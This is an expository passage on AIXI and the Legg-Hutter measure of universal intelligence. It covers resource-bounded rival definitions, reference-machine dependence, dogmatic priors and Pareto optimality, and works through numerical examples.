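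### What AIXI is optimal at

AIXI's achievements are easy to overstate. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong argues that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and he uses AIXI as a theoretical example. A draft he posted on LessWrong called AIXI the best possible agent for maximising a utility function (any rule that scores outcomes). A commenter replied that this was false, and Armstrong thanked them for the correction.

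The commenter described AIXI more carefully, as the best agent at maximising a function of its own sense data, provided that it is separate from its environment, has unlimited computing power and a halting oracle, and faces a computable environment. Even then, it is best only according to someone whose beliefs about the possible environments match AIXI's prior. Yudkowsky's own technical summary of AIXI includes most of these conditions.

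The phrase "sense data" excludes goals that concern the world itself. AIXI could maximise the number of paperclips its camera shows, but then a photograph of paperclips would count as much as real ones. To maximise real paperclips, it would have to find them in its hypotheses about the world, which are arbitrary programs with no common format. One might track atoms and another only patterns of pixels, so no single rule could count the paperclips in all of them.

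AIXI is separate from its environment in the sense that only actions and percepts pass between them. Nothing in the environment can read, interrupt or change AIXI's calculations.

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, which no computer can do, however fast. A program that can consult one can compute exactly the limit-computable quantities, which include Leike and Hutter's modified agent but not AIXI in its usual form. Yudkowsky specifies a "high-level" halting oracle in his summary, which is safer than saying an ordinary one is enough.

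The environment has to be computable because otherwise AIXI might have no correct hypothesis. *From AGI to ASI* assumes that a Turing machine could simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. This assumption is widely accepted, but Roger Penrose, for example, has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate.

The condition about beliefs matters because AIXI's average depends on its weights. In the two-program example, someone who thought the 5-bit program more likely would expect an agent that went right to do better than AIXI.

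### Harmless for which question?

Whether AIXI is a useful idealisation depends on the question. Ignoring computing time makes sense when studying how little data an agent could learn from, because the aim is to separate data requirements from computing requirements. AIXI is no help in studying how an agent should divide a limited amount of thinking time, because it has unlimited computing time. Anyone who uses AIXI as an idealisation therefore has to say which of its assumptions matter for the question at hand.

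AIXI's assumption of a boundary between agent and environment also suits some systems better than others. It is nearly accurate for a program that plays a video game from outside the game. Even *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is mainly about agents that are part of their environment, calls AIXI a good theoretical model for agents that aren't. For a robot that has to keep its own processor from overheating, the assumption leaves out the problem in question, which is that the environment can affect the robot's own computation.

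In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Rob Bensinger argues that the boundary is a much worse fault than uncomputability. More computing power would let people build closer approximations of AIXI, but AIXI itself has no way to represent its own hardware. Bensinger concludes that the field needs a new theory. Wyeth agrees that the boundary is the assumption at issue but expects a small modification of AIXI to be enough, noting that humans got by for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from the physical world.

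Physicists can check an idealisation by experiment, but nobody can run AIXI, so mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed. *Unbounded analysis* warns of two. One is to assume away the hard part of a problem. Suppose the question is how an agent could safely build a successor at least as capable as itself. The problem looks easy if the agent can simulate the successor exactly to see what it will do, but the agent must then be larger than its successor, so the model leaves out the successors the question was about.

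The other mistake is to use a symbol for the hard part of a problem without saying how to compute it. For example, someone might add a term to an agent's calculation that stands for "the value of everything my actions do to my own hardware". *Unbounded analysis* suggests asking whether one could write the program, given unlimited computing power to run it. A formula with this undefined term fails the test, even if it looks rigorous.

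### A rival foundation

Vanessa Kosoy also wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, in her case to make AI safe. Her "learning-theoretic agenda", first described in 2018, builds on learning theory, the study of how much experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Learning theorists usually start with a bound on lost reward and ask in which environments an agent could meet it, whereas Hutter started with every computable environment, where traps rule out any general bound.

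Traps are a problem for Kosoy too. If they are possible, it is unclear how to define how fast an agent learns, and finding the best action can be intractable even with a few simple hypotheses. She also uses idealised models. She expects one of them, which ignores computing time, to be only a toy, and says that a more realistic version would take it into account.

Her approach differs most from Hutter's in what it counts as a hypothesis. Each of AIXI's hypotheses describes the entire environment, and the theory assumes that one of them is correct. A real agent is usually much simpler than its environment and can't hold a complete description of it. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy helped develop, a hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, it might specify that every second bit will be 0 and leave the other bits open. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected reward in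 the worst case that the hypothesis allows. This gives it some protection against what it doesn't know, but it may also reject an action that would usually bring a high reward, only because the hypothesis doesn't rule out a bad outcome.

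## The case that AIXI says little about practical systems

Sceptics of AIXI believe that practical intelligence consists largely of deciding how to use limited time and memory, so a definition that puts no limit on computation leaves out what it ought to explain. Some also object that Hutter's equation specifies what the best agent would do but gives no method for approximating it. Either complaint could be right without the other, since Υ might be a perfect definition of intelligence and no help to an engineer, or a bad definition whose best agent happened to be easy to approximate.

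### Intelligence as a response to scarcity

A person facing a hard problem recalls similar ones, ignores most possibilities and at some point decides to stop thinking. Someone with unlimited time and a perfect memory wouldn't need to do any of this, and AIXI does none of it. It keeps its whole history, checks every program against that history and considers every possible future.

Legg and Hutter were themselves reluctant to credit an agent that solved a hard problem only by trying everything for a very long time. AIXI also tries everything, but in its calculations between turns, where failed attempts don't reduce its reward. A sceptic can fairly ask why exhaustive search should count as the highest form of intelligence when it happens inside the agent.

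Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). According to *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022), "insufficient" means that the system has too little memory to store everything and too little time to process it, must work in real time, and faces tasks whose content nobody specified before building it. Adapting includes deciding how to divide limited resources among unlimited demands.

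AIXI lacks knowledge of its environment at the start, but it never lacks memory or time. It therefore isn't intelligent in Wang's sense, even though it ranks highest on Legg and Hutter's scale.

Wang judges definitions by four criteria: closeness to common usage, a sharp boundary, fruitfulness for research and simplicity. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) traces them to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who used similar criteria to clarify the word "probability". One of Carnap's examples is "fish", which in everyday speech once included whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded whales, and its usefulness to science was worth the loss of familiarity. A definition of intelligence may likewise depart from common usage if it leads to more discoveries, so the fact that people usually associate intelligence with limited minds isn't decisive.

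Neither definition is clearly better by these criteria. Υ is far more exact. Wang argues that his definition explains many features of human thought, but it provides no number for ranking two systems. It also barely addresses success, even though a system could adapt constantly and still do badly. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about intelligent animals and human experts.

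### Dividing achievement by cost

In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel generalises Legg and Hutter's measure, then adds an "efficient" version that divides an agent's success by the computation it uses. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 of the available reward using 1,000 units of computation, and another earns 0.6 using 10. The first scores 0.0009 per unit and the second scores 0.06, about 67 times as much. AIXI, which uses infinite computation, would drop from the top of the scale to the bottom.

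Under a plain ratio, an agent that always presses the same button might outrank both of the others by earning 0.1 with a single unit of computation. Avoiding this requires setting a minimum level of success or giving every agent the same computation budget.

Goertzel's account of how limits shape a mind is a better argument for the sceptics. He holds that a system with feasible resources and the kinds of goals people have needs several kinds of memory, including separate ones for facts, skills and past events. Each forms knowledge in its own way, and each must detect when it is stuck and draw on the others, which he calls "cognitive synergy". AIXI needs only a record of its history and one procedure for using it. If Goertzel is right, much of the structure of a practical mind exists because resources are scarce, and a theory without scarcity gives no reason to expect that structure.

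### Chollet's objection

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, is most concerned with information as a scarce resource. He argues that developers can produce skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a program could store game situations, each with a good action, and respond to anything new by copying the action from the most similar stored situation. With unlimited recorded play it could master any video game, yet it would hardly generalise at all. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

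Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula averages over a chosen set of tasks, and in simplified form it is

$$\text{intelligence} = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

The value of a task is how much the evaluators care about it. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a program that did perfectly in training would need a lot of rewriting to do well afterwards. Priors are how much of a solution the system contains at the start, and experience is how much relevant new information it receives during training.

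Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The faster learner needs experience of 0.3, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. The slower learner needs 0.8, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. The faster learner therefore counts as twice as intelligent on that task.

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every system on one absolute scale. He thinks human intelligence is broad but still specialised, much as a fit person can run, swim and climb but couldn't survive on Venus. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet argues that because even human intelligence works only within a certain range of tasks, a measure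 of intelligence must state its range, and that human tasks are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess for now. He calls a human-centred frame of reference "not only legitimate" but necessary.

This is a serious objection to Υ's weights, but it gives only limited support to the argument from scarcity. Chollet's main formula doesn't count computation, so it doesn't penalise an agent for using unlimited computing power. He lists computing time, energy and risk as factors that others might want to add. The two sides are fairly close on data, because Υ also favours agents that learn quickly. Chollet's formula uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure information, so nobody can compute it exactly either. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) describes his definition as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's.

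### Which resources count

More recent definitions differ on whether to account for computation. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) does so most explicitly. It defines intelligence as the "resource-bounded capacity" of an adaptive system to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves its prediction, control and robustness across a range of environments. The definition includes finite energy, time and memory, and a huge random table doesn't qualify just because it contains many states. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* also adopts a definition that covers how much data and energy a system needs.

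*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) continues Chollet's work on benchmarks with a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. It defines intelligence as efficiency and names data, time, computation and risk as resources, but then combines them into a single number, the count of actions a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen. Although this makes people and machines easy to compare, the count leaves out how long a system computes between actions. A system that computes for a week before each move gets the same score as one that moves at once, if both use the same number of moves. Such a test would therefore not penalize AIXI for its infinite computation.

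*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that Chollet's approach, which counts the actions or examples a system uses, makes it harder to succeed just by accumulating training data. The paper also warns that a benchmark built around one kind of abstract puzzle may only measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

### Two different quantities

Legg and Hutter had already considered definitions that mention limited resources in 2007, including an earlier version of Wang's. They called such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They reasoned that if every real agent has limited resources, the definition needn't say so, and that if someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, showing that the limits aren't fundamental, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagined a rat that could learn and solve problems as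 well as a person, and they argued that nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

They answer that achievement and efficiency are different quantities. They accept that efficiency matters, and they describe finding algorithms with the most intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of AI. But calculating intelligence per unit of computation requires a measure of intelligence first.

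*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) follows this pattern in a study of energy efficiency. It starts from Υ, calls it practically uncomputable, and replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. This supports Legg and Hutter's claim that a study of efficiency needs a measure of achievement. It also gives the sceptics some support, because the measure the paper uses is an ordinary weighted test score, which requires neither Kolmogorov complexity nor AIXI.

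The rat example works well against Goertzel's ratio but less well against Wang's definition, which doesn't rank the rat above the person because it only requires that both adapt with limited means. Wang's definition also wouldn't exclude a vastly more powerful computer, provided that the demands on the computer could still exceed its capacity. It excludes only a machine with unlimited resources, such as AIXI.

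Legg and Hutter's word "superfluous" is also too quick. In their framework the environment waits for the agent, so a machine that takes a year over each action scores the same as one that takes a second, if their actions are identical. The limits of real machines don't automatically show up in the score. There is a possible repair, which is to let the environment run on a clock and treat every tick without an answer as the action "do nothing". A slow machine would then miss opportunities and earn less, with no change to the formula for Υ. (AIXI would still answer at every tick.)

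With that repair, the argument from scarcity doesn't give a good reason to reject Υ as a measure of achievement, since Υ can rank agents without explaining how they work. But the argument remains a strong objection to treating AIXI as an explanation of intelligence. An account of how practical minds work has to explain how they choose what to remember and what to ignore, and AIXI doesn't have to make those choices.

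### The "maximally intelligent being"

The argument about method came up in an online discussion in 2010. A critic complained that AI researchers write as if perfect intelligence were possible and end up claiming to have developed a "maximally intelligent being" that is completely useless. The critic concluded that there must be a mistake somewhere, since intelligence is useful. A defender replied that the idea of universal intelligence was valuable and asked where Legg and Hutter had said that AIXI was useless. The critic had no such statement to cite, but pointed out that AIXI was uncomputable and that its inventors had no working code that solved an actual problem better than existing methods.

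The apparent contradiction in this complaint comes from confusing an agent with a description of one. An AIXI agent, if one existed, could be extremely useful to whoever controlled its rewards, but Hutter produced an equation. Similarly, a description of a doctor who always makes the best possible diagnosis is of little use to a patient, but that doesn't make the description wrong or good diagnosis useless.

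Even *From AGI to ASI*, which calls AIXI the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, accepts that a significant gap remains between AIXI theory and current practice.

A later online debate began with an essay arguing that artificial general intelligence would be useless, partly because nobody could define superhuman intelligence. A commenter offered AIXI as a definition that doesn't refer to humans. The essayist dismissed it as "an empty formalism with no practical application", and maintained that a definition nobody can use to build an intelligent agent isn't a definition.

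That standard is too strict. "The shortest route that visits every town in Europe" defines a route exactly, even if no one has a practical way to find it. The commenter had brought up AIXI only as a definition, while the writer was asking for a method. The commenter had already conceded that one known way of approximating AIXI, random sampling, was not a good path to general intelligence.

The writer also objected that AIXI assumes exploration requires no resources, whereas real experiments take a great deal of money and time. This is partly a misreading. AIXI loses reward when it runs a bad experiment, as any other agent does, and the theory treats only its calculations as needing no resources. *From AGI to ASI* supports the wider point that experiments are slow, noting that manipulating matter takes time and energy however clever the agent is.

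The writer's better objection was that the commenter hadn't shown that a practical version could work. Simulating a single gene for a few nanoseconds already took a supercomputer days, and a useful approximation of AIXI might need more computing power than the universe could supply. The commenter had mentioned that existing approximations behave somewhat intelligently. The writer replied that a parrot can also learn simple language tasks, but nobody takes this as evidence that parrots are the future of language software.

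### Is it like approximating an integral?

The commenter replied that this argument would rule out most of engineering. An integral, such as the area under a curve, is defined by a sum with ever more and thinner slices. Nobody can add up infinitely many slices, but engineers get a good enough answer by adding up a finite number. The commenter also quoted a comparison with a cake recipe that requires half a cup of water counted out molecule by molecule, when a cook with a measuring cup would get nearly the same cake.

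The reply shows that a definition can involve infinity and still be useful. But engineers trust numerical integration because they can calculate how wrong it might be. For example, the area under the curve *x*² between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/3, and estimating it with *n* strips with straight tops gives an error of 1/(6*n*²). Ten strips give 0.335, and using ten times as many makes the error a hundred times smaller. For any reasonably smooth curve, a similar formula gives the largest possible error in advance, so an engineer knows how many strips to use.

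The equivalent for AIXI would be a formula for the most reward an agent could lose by using only a given amount of computation. AIXI's planning and its prediction each need such a formula.

The loss from planning only a limited number of turns ahead has a bound, at least when the agent knows the environment's probabilities and discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, an agent that plans *m* turns ahead and ignores the rest loses at most 0.95*ᵐ* of the largest total reward it could have earned. The table compares this with the integral, assuming the agent has two possible actions and two possible percepts each turn and examines every future.

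| Error no larger than | Strips needed for the integral | Turns to plan ahead | Futures to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 90 | about 10⁵⁴ |
| 0.0001 | 41 | 180 | about 10¹⁰⁸ |

The error shrinks at a known rate in both cases, but the work needed to reduce it is completely different. Cleverer planning can avoid most of this work in many environments. The formula alone does not justify the commenter's optimism, though, and experiments are needed to show how far such planning has taken actual approximations.

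The situation is worse for prediction, because a computer can only estimate the universal prior from below, and it can't compute a bound on the missing weight that shrinks towards zero as it does more work. With such a bound, it could keep going until the missing weight was small enough, and so calculate the prior to any desired accuracy, which is impossible because the universal prior is uncomputable.

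Leike and Hutter's limit-computable version of AIXI has the same problem, because nobody can tell when its answer is final, whereas someone calculating an integral knows when to stop.

The recipe works for a similar reason. A few extra drops of water hardly change a cake, and the cook can see roughly how much is in the cup. A small amount of missing weight would also make little difference to AIXI's reward, but nobody can tell how much is missing. It could be most of the total, as it was in the earlier example when the 3-bit program was slow to finish.

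Restricting AIXI to a fixed list of hypotheses and giving each a time limit can give a computable error bound. But this bound measures only how close the agent is to the best agent for that list, and how much the list leaves out remains unknown.

Estimating an agent's score on Υ is closer to numerical integration than approximating AIXI is. Legg and Hutter suggest testing the agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments. If the probability of drawing each environment is proportional to its weight and every score lies between 0 and 1, the average over 10,000 environments has a standard error of at most 0.005, and four times as many environments halve that bound. But some programs will stop responding with no sign of whether they will ever continue, and some environments may give their reward only after the test has ended, so cutting the test short adds an error of unknown size.

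Legg and Hutter leave computing time out of their definition of an agent's intelligence, but include it as a property of the environments when they propose how to measure that intelligence. To make a test workable, they would replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts a program's running time, such as Leonid Levin's. They remark that people wouldn't usually call a short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which asks people to continue sequences such as a, d, g, j, already used Levin's measure. In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test.

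## How much the definition settles

AIXI gets the top score on Υ only if Υ uses the same reference machine as AIXI, and the definition doesn't specify which machine to use. *From AGI to ASI* describes the universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice". That fairly describes the rule that each extra bit halves a program's weight, but the number of bits depends on the machine. For prediction, it is roughly true that the choice of machine makes little difference.

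### Why the machine matters little for prediction

Since switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, the universal priors of two machines never differ by more than a fixed factor. If machine *V* needs 200 bits to imitate machine *U*, for example, no string's probability on *V* is less than 1/2²⁰⁰ of its probability on *U*. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the general statement, that for some positive constants *c* and *C*

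$$c \cdot \xi_U(x) \le \xi_V(x) \le C \cdot \xi_U(x) \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

According to the paper, algorithmic information theorists therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for all universal machines. The paper applies the same rule to its own theory, which predicts only what doesn't depend on the machine.

Even a factor of 2²⁰⁰ adds only a fixed amount to the bound on the predictor's total loss, however long the sequence. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, measures log loss, which is 1 bit for giving probability 1/2 to what actually happened, 2 bits for giving it 1/4, and so on. Over a sequence of any length, the universal predictor's total loss exceeds that of a computable rival by less than the length of the rival's shortest program. If that program is 50 bits long on *U* and 250 on *V*, then over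 a million symbols even the larger bound averages only 0.00025 bits per symbol.

The guarantee is weaker for short sequences. Young points out that a poor enough machine can make the bound arbitrarily large, and a bound of 1,000 errors doesn't help someone who needs only the next hundred symbols. But the errors do eventually stop, because a predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly. An agent, by contrast, sees only the results of the actions it takes.

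### Stay or try

Suppose an agent has two actions, staying and trying, and only two environments, one good and one bad, fit its history. Each step the agent stays, it receives a reward of 0.5 and learns nothing about which environment it is in. Trying is irreversible and leads to a reward of 1 per step forever in the good environment, or 0 in the bad one.

On one reference machine, the good environment's program is 10 bits long and the bad one's is 12. The ratio of their weights is 4 to 1, so the good environment has probability 0.8. Trying has an expected reward of 0.8 a step, which is more than 0.5, so AIXI tries.

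On another machine, the good environment takes 15 bits and the bad one still takes 12. The ratio is then 1 to 8, so the good environment has probability 1/9. Trying has an expected reward of only about 0.11 a step, so AIXI stays. It learns nothing by staying, so after a million steps the probability is still 1/9 and its choice is the same. If the good environment is the real one, AIXI gives up half of the available reward forever.

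The Legg-Hutter scores change in the same way. Scale the rewards so that 1 a step for ever counts as a total of 1. On the first machine, the two environments contribute

$$\Upsilon(\text{try}) = 2^{-10} \cdot 1 + 2^{-12} \cdot 0 \approx 0.00098, \qquad \Upsilon(\text{stay}) = 0.5\,(2^{-10} + 2^{-12}) \approx 0.00061.$$

On the second machine, they contribute

$$\Upsilon(\text{try}) = 2^{-15} \cdot 1 + 2^{-12} \cdot 0 \approx 0.00003, \qquad \Upsilon(\text{stay}) = 0.5\,(2^{-15} + 2^{-12}) \approx 0.00014.$$

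On the first machine, trying scores 1.6 times as much as staying, but on the second, staying scores 4.5 times as much as trying. A five-bit difference in one program changes which policy counts as more intelligent, though it would hardly matter for prediction.

The problem can remain even if the action is reversible. Suppose the agent can go back to staying after one bad step, and discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. On the second machine, AIXI now tries, because it risks only one step's reward. Trying is worth about 0.53 a step on average, against 0.5 for staying. But if the good environment needed a 17-bit program, its probability would be 1/33, trying would be worth about 0.49, and AIXI would stay forever to avoid a single bad step.

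### How to make AIXI follow any policy

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how to construct, for any computable policy, a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it yields even a little reward. They call this a dogmatic prior.

The construction starts from an ordinary universal prior ξ and a policy π, such as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent obeys π. The first time the agent disobeys, ν sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 for ever. They then mix the two, using a small number ε:

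$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The mixture ξ′ is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some positive weight. While the agent follows π, the two parts of the mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights, and the weight the agent gives to hell stays at 1/(1+ε) of the total.

With ε = 0.01, for example, AIXI is 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. Even if disobeying would otherwise earn the maximum reward of 1, its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01. If doing nothing has an expected value of 0.02 under the original prior, it has the same value under the new one, so AIXI does nothing. It disobeys only if the expected value of obeying falls to about 0.01.

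If the agent has a fixed lifetime, as in Hutter's one-line equation, Leike and Hutter can choose ε small enough that AIXI never deviates from a given policy. Every policy is then what AIXI would do under some universal prior, so "maximises Legg-Hutter intelligence" rules out no behaviour until someone specifies the universal Turing machine. With an infinite future, the result covers computable policies, and AIXI can be made to imitate one for so long that its later rewards hardly count.

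Dogmatic priors can also make AIXI do badly at simple tasks. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, AIXI can get stuck on any slot machine that pays something on average. Leike and Hutter also describe a prediction task with a reward of 1 for each correct bit. If the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI averages 1/3 per turn, while random guessing would average 1/2. Hutter had found only weak results about how well AIXI predicts in such tasks, and this example shows that a stronger result would need some condition on the universal Turing machine that defines the prior.

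Leike and Hutter's other construction, the indifference prior, makes AIXI indifferent between all policies. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and lives for *m* turns. On the new machine, every program starts with a key of *m* bits. On each turn where the key has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the environment. All the keys have the same length and therefore the same weight. Whatever the agent does, the environment receives every possible sequence of actions with equal weight, so all policies have the same expected reward. This machine is easier to dismiss, because every program on it is longer than *m* bits and an agent with a longer lifetime would need a different machine.

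Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would almost surely end up acting optimally in any computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this is false in general, because one can choose a prior that prevents it.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal on every machine. This gives AIXI no objective standing over other policies, because Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class of environments includes everything computable.

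No policy, however clever, does at least as well as a foolish one in every environment and better in at least one. If the clever policy does better somewhere, the two must at some point choose different actions after the same history. One can then write a program that reproduces this history and checks the next action. If it is the foolish policy's action, the program gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and otherwise it gives 0. The foolish policy therefore does better in this environment.

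The program needs to store only a finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policies aren't. It also has finitely many states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments. Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal was correct, but a policy of always pressing the same button is Pareto optimal too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore rejects Pareto optimality as a useful notion of optimality for general agents.

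### Changing the judge

Leike and Hutter then apply these constructions to Υ. An agent that minimises its expected reward, the opposite of AIXI, gets the lowest possible score. A finite table of that agent's early actions is a computable policy, so there is a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI follow it. If Υ uses the original machine, AIXI with this prior gets almost the lowest possible score.

One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the machine that Υ uses. Suppose 99% of the weight goes to an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. And for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine that gives it close to the highest score any policy can get.

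Hibbard found a simpler form of this problem seven years earlier, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008). He builds a machine that runs a chosen environment when given the one-bit program "1". Programs for all other environments must start with a long row of zeros. The chosen environment gets half the weight, and with ten or more zeros, all the others together get less than 0.001. If the chosen environment is chess, an agent's intelligence is almost exactly half its chess score. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter ranked near the bottom, could then outrank far more general agents.

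More generally, the argument about Pareto optimality shows that if two policies ever act differently after a shared history, and rewards after that point still count, no ranking of the two holds on every universal machine. There is an environment where the first policy earns more reward and another where the second does. A machine that gives nearly all the weight to one of these environments ranks the policy that does better there higher.

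Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a "relative theory", though they allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI. "Subjective" here means relative to the choice of universal Turing machine. Once someone chooses the machine, every policy has an exact score and the maximum is well defined.

Their proofs show that bad machines exist, but not that AIXI would behave absurdly on a machine that anyone would ordinarily choose. However, the reversal in the stay-or-try example requires no rigging, only two machines on which the length of one environment's program differs by five bits. It could happen with reasonable machines whenever an agent has to decide whether to take a risk without being able to find out more first.

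### Does the machine represent knowledge?

Wyeth accepts the mathematics but doesn't think it counts against AIXI. He thinks it unsurprising that the choice of machine encodes some knowledge, because how simple an idea is depends on the language used to express it. He also considers it reasonable for AIXI to refuse to explore when it judges the risk too high, since an agent that sees an 8/9 chance of exploration ruining it permanently has a good reason not to explore.

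Wyeth also points out that AIXI keeps learning about whatever it experiences. Hutter proved, in a theorem that Leike and Hutter cite, that while AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of the reward that policy will bring converges to the truth, whichever universal machine is used. It may stay wrong about actions it never takes. He therefore suggests correcting AIXI's beliefs by giving it a suitable history as data, instead of leaving it to discover everything alone.

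This works very well against a dogmatic prior. If a teacher forces AIXI to disobey once and the next reward is positive, the history contradicts ν, and its weight drops to zero, leaving the original prior ξ. In the stay-or-try example, however, the only informative action is the irreversible one, so the teacher would have to take that risk for the agent.

Wyeth's reply is a good defence of AIXI as an agent, because no general agent can know in advance which untested actions are safe, and someone has to supply its initial assumptions. The reply is a weaker defence of Υ as a definition of intelligence. If the machine encodes knowledge, an agent's score partly reflects how well its assumptions match those of whoever chose the machine. In the example, the agent that stays and the agent that tries may be equally good at learning and planning, and differ only in what they initially consider likely.

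### The search for a natural machine

If some universal machine were the natural one, AIXI and Υ could use it and the dispute would end. In 2005 Hutter suggested accepting a new machine only if an established reference machine can imitate it with a short program. One could also require that the new machine can imitate the reference machine with a short program. These requirements should exclude machines with very short programs for strange environments.

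Leike and Hutter object that someone must still choose the established machine. Judging by their figures, a limit on extra bits would also have to be strict to exclude the machine behind a dogmatic prior when the policy is as simple as "do nothing". With ε = 0.01, that machine needs only about seven extra bits to run programs written for the original. In the other direction, the original needs enough extra bits to describe itself, the policy and ε, plus a constant, and such a simple policy adds very little. The indifference prior is easier to exclude, since its machine needs *m* extra bits to run the original's programs.

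In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a starting point. He imagined moving at random between universal machines, with a higher chance of moving to ones that are easy to simulate. If the proportion of time spent on each machine stabilized, those proportions could serve as weights that nobody had to choose. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no stable proportions exist.

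Another idea is to average over all universal machines. Young does this to describe ideal learning from a set of documents, where the order of the documents shouldn't matter. His method gives each universal machine a starting weight, then shifts weight towards the machines whose priors fit the documents best. Its average excess error falls to zero as the documents accumulate. But Young also proves that these averages are exactly the ordinary universal priors, so choosing the weights is another way of choosing a machine.

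Young presents this as a partial answer to the question of natural machines. He argues that if some kinds of machine are better for prediction, a definition of them can't allow arbitrary weights over universal machines. This rules out some definitions without providing one.

### Restricting the environments

Hibbard would change the set of environments, testing agents only in those with finitely many states. He cites Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe holds at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information, which would mean that it too has finitely many states. A minimum size would keep a handful of tiny environments from dominating the score. With a maximum size as well, the set would be finite, so the weights wouldn't have to shrink towards zero, and complex environments could count for more than simple ones.

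Hibbard proves that weighting all environments of the same size equally, which might seem the most neutral choice, gives every agent the same score if the environments never return to an earlier state. That score is the average of the possible rewards, so if the only rewards are 0 and 1, a brilliant agent and a random one both score 0.5.

His proof pairs environments. For any environment, state and action, there is a copy of the environment that differs only in the reward for that action in that state. The agent can visit the state at most once, so it behaves identically in both environments until it gets there, and it has seen nothing that distinguishes them. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 at this point, there is another that gives 0. The same is true at every other point, so no policy can do better than average.

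Hibbard argues that the condition holds for the real universe, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from returning to an earlier state. Agents can still differ in how well they do in reality. People can learn from events that resemble earlier ones, but under equal weights the past gives no information about the future. A useful measure therefore needs unequal weights that favour environments with some regularity.

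Hibbard proposes that environments be short programs in an ordinary programming language, with fixed memory and limits on program length. Actions and observations would be numbers, so that similar actions would usually have similar effects, as they do in the physical world.

This is a sensible design for a test, and the limits prevent one environment from taking half the weight by having a one-bit program. But someone must choose the language and the limits, and an ordinary language could still give one of the stay-or-try environments a program a few bits shorter than the other's. Restricting the environments also doesn't stop dogmatic priors if the weights can still be chosen freely. Leike and Hutter say that any agent that averages over environments that respond to its actions is vulnerable when anyone can reweight those environments arbitrarily.

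They mention an exception for agents that consider only environments where the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and where the agent can always get back to where it was. If such an agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes, it eventually acts optimally. The reversible version of the stay-or-try example suggests that this is because one bad step matters less the further ahead the agent looks. With a probability of 1/33 for the good environment, AIXI stays at a discount rate of 0.95, but at 0.99 trying is worth about 0.51 and AIXI tries.

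### Agents that keep exploring

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start earning reward early, when it still depends heavily on its prior, and it may never explore enough to correct that prior. A different agent could be built to explore regardless of its prior. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses one that uses a method William Thompson proposed in 1933.

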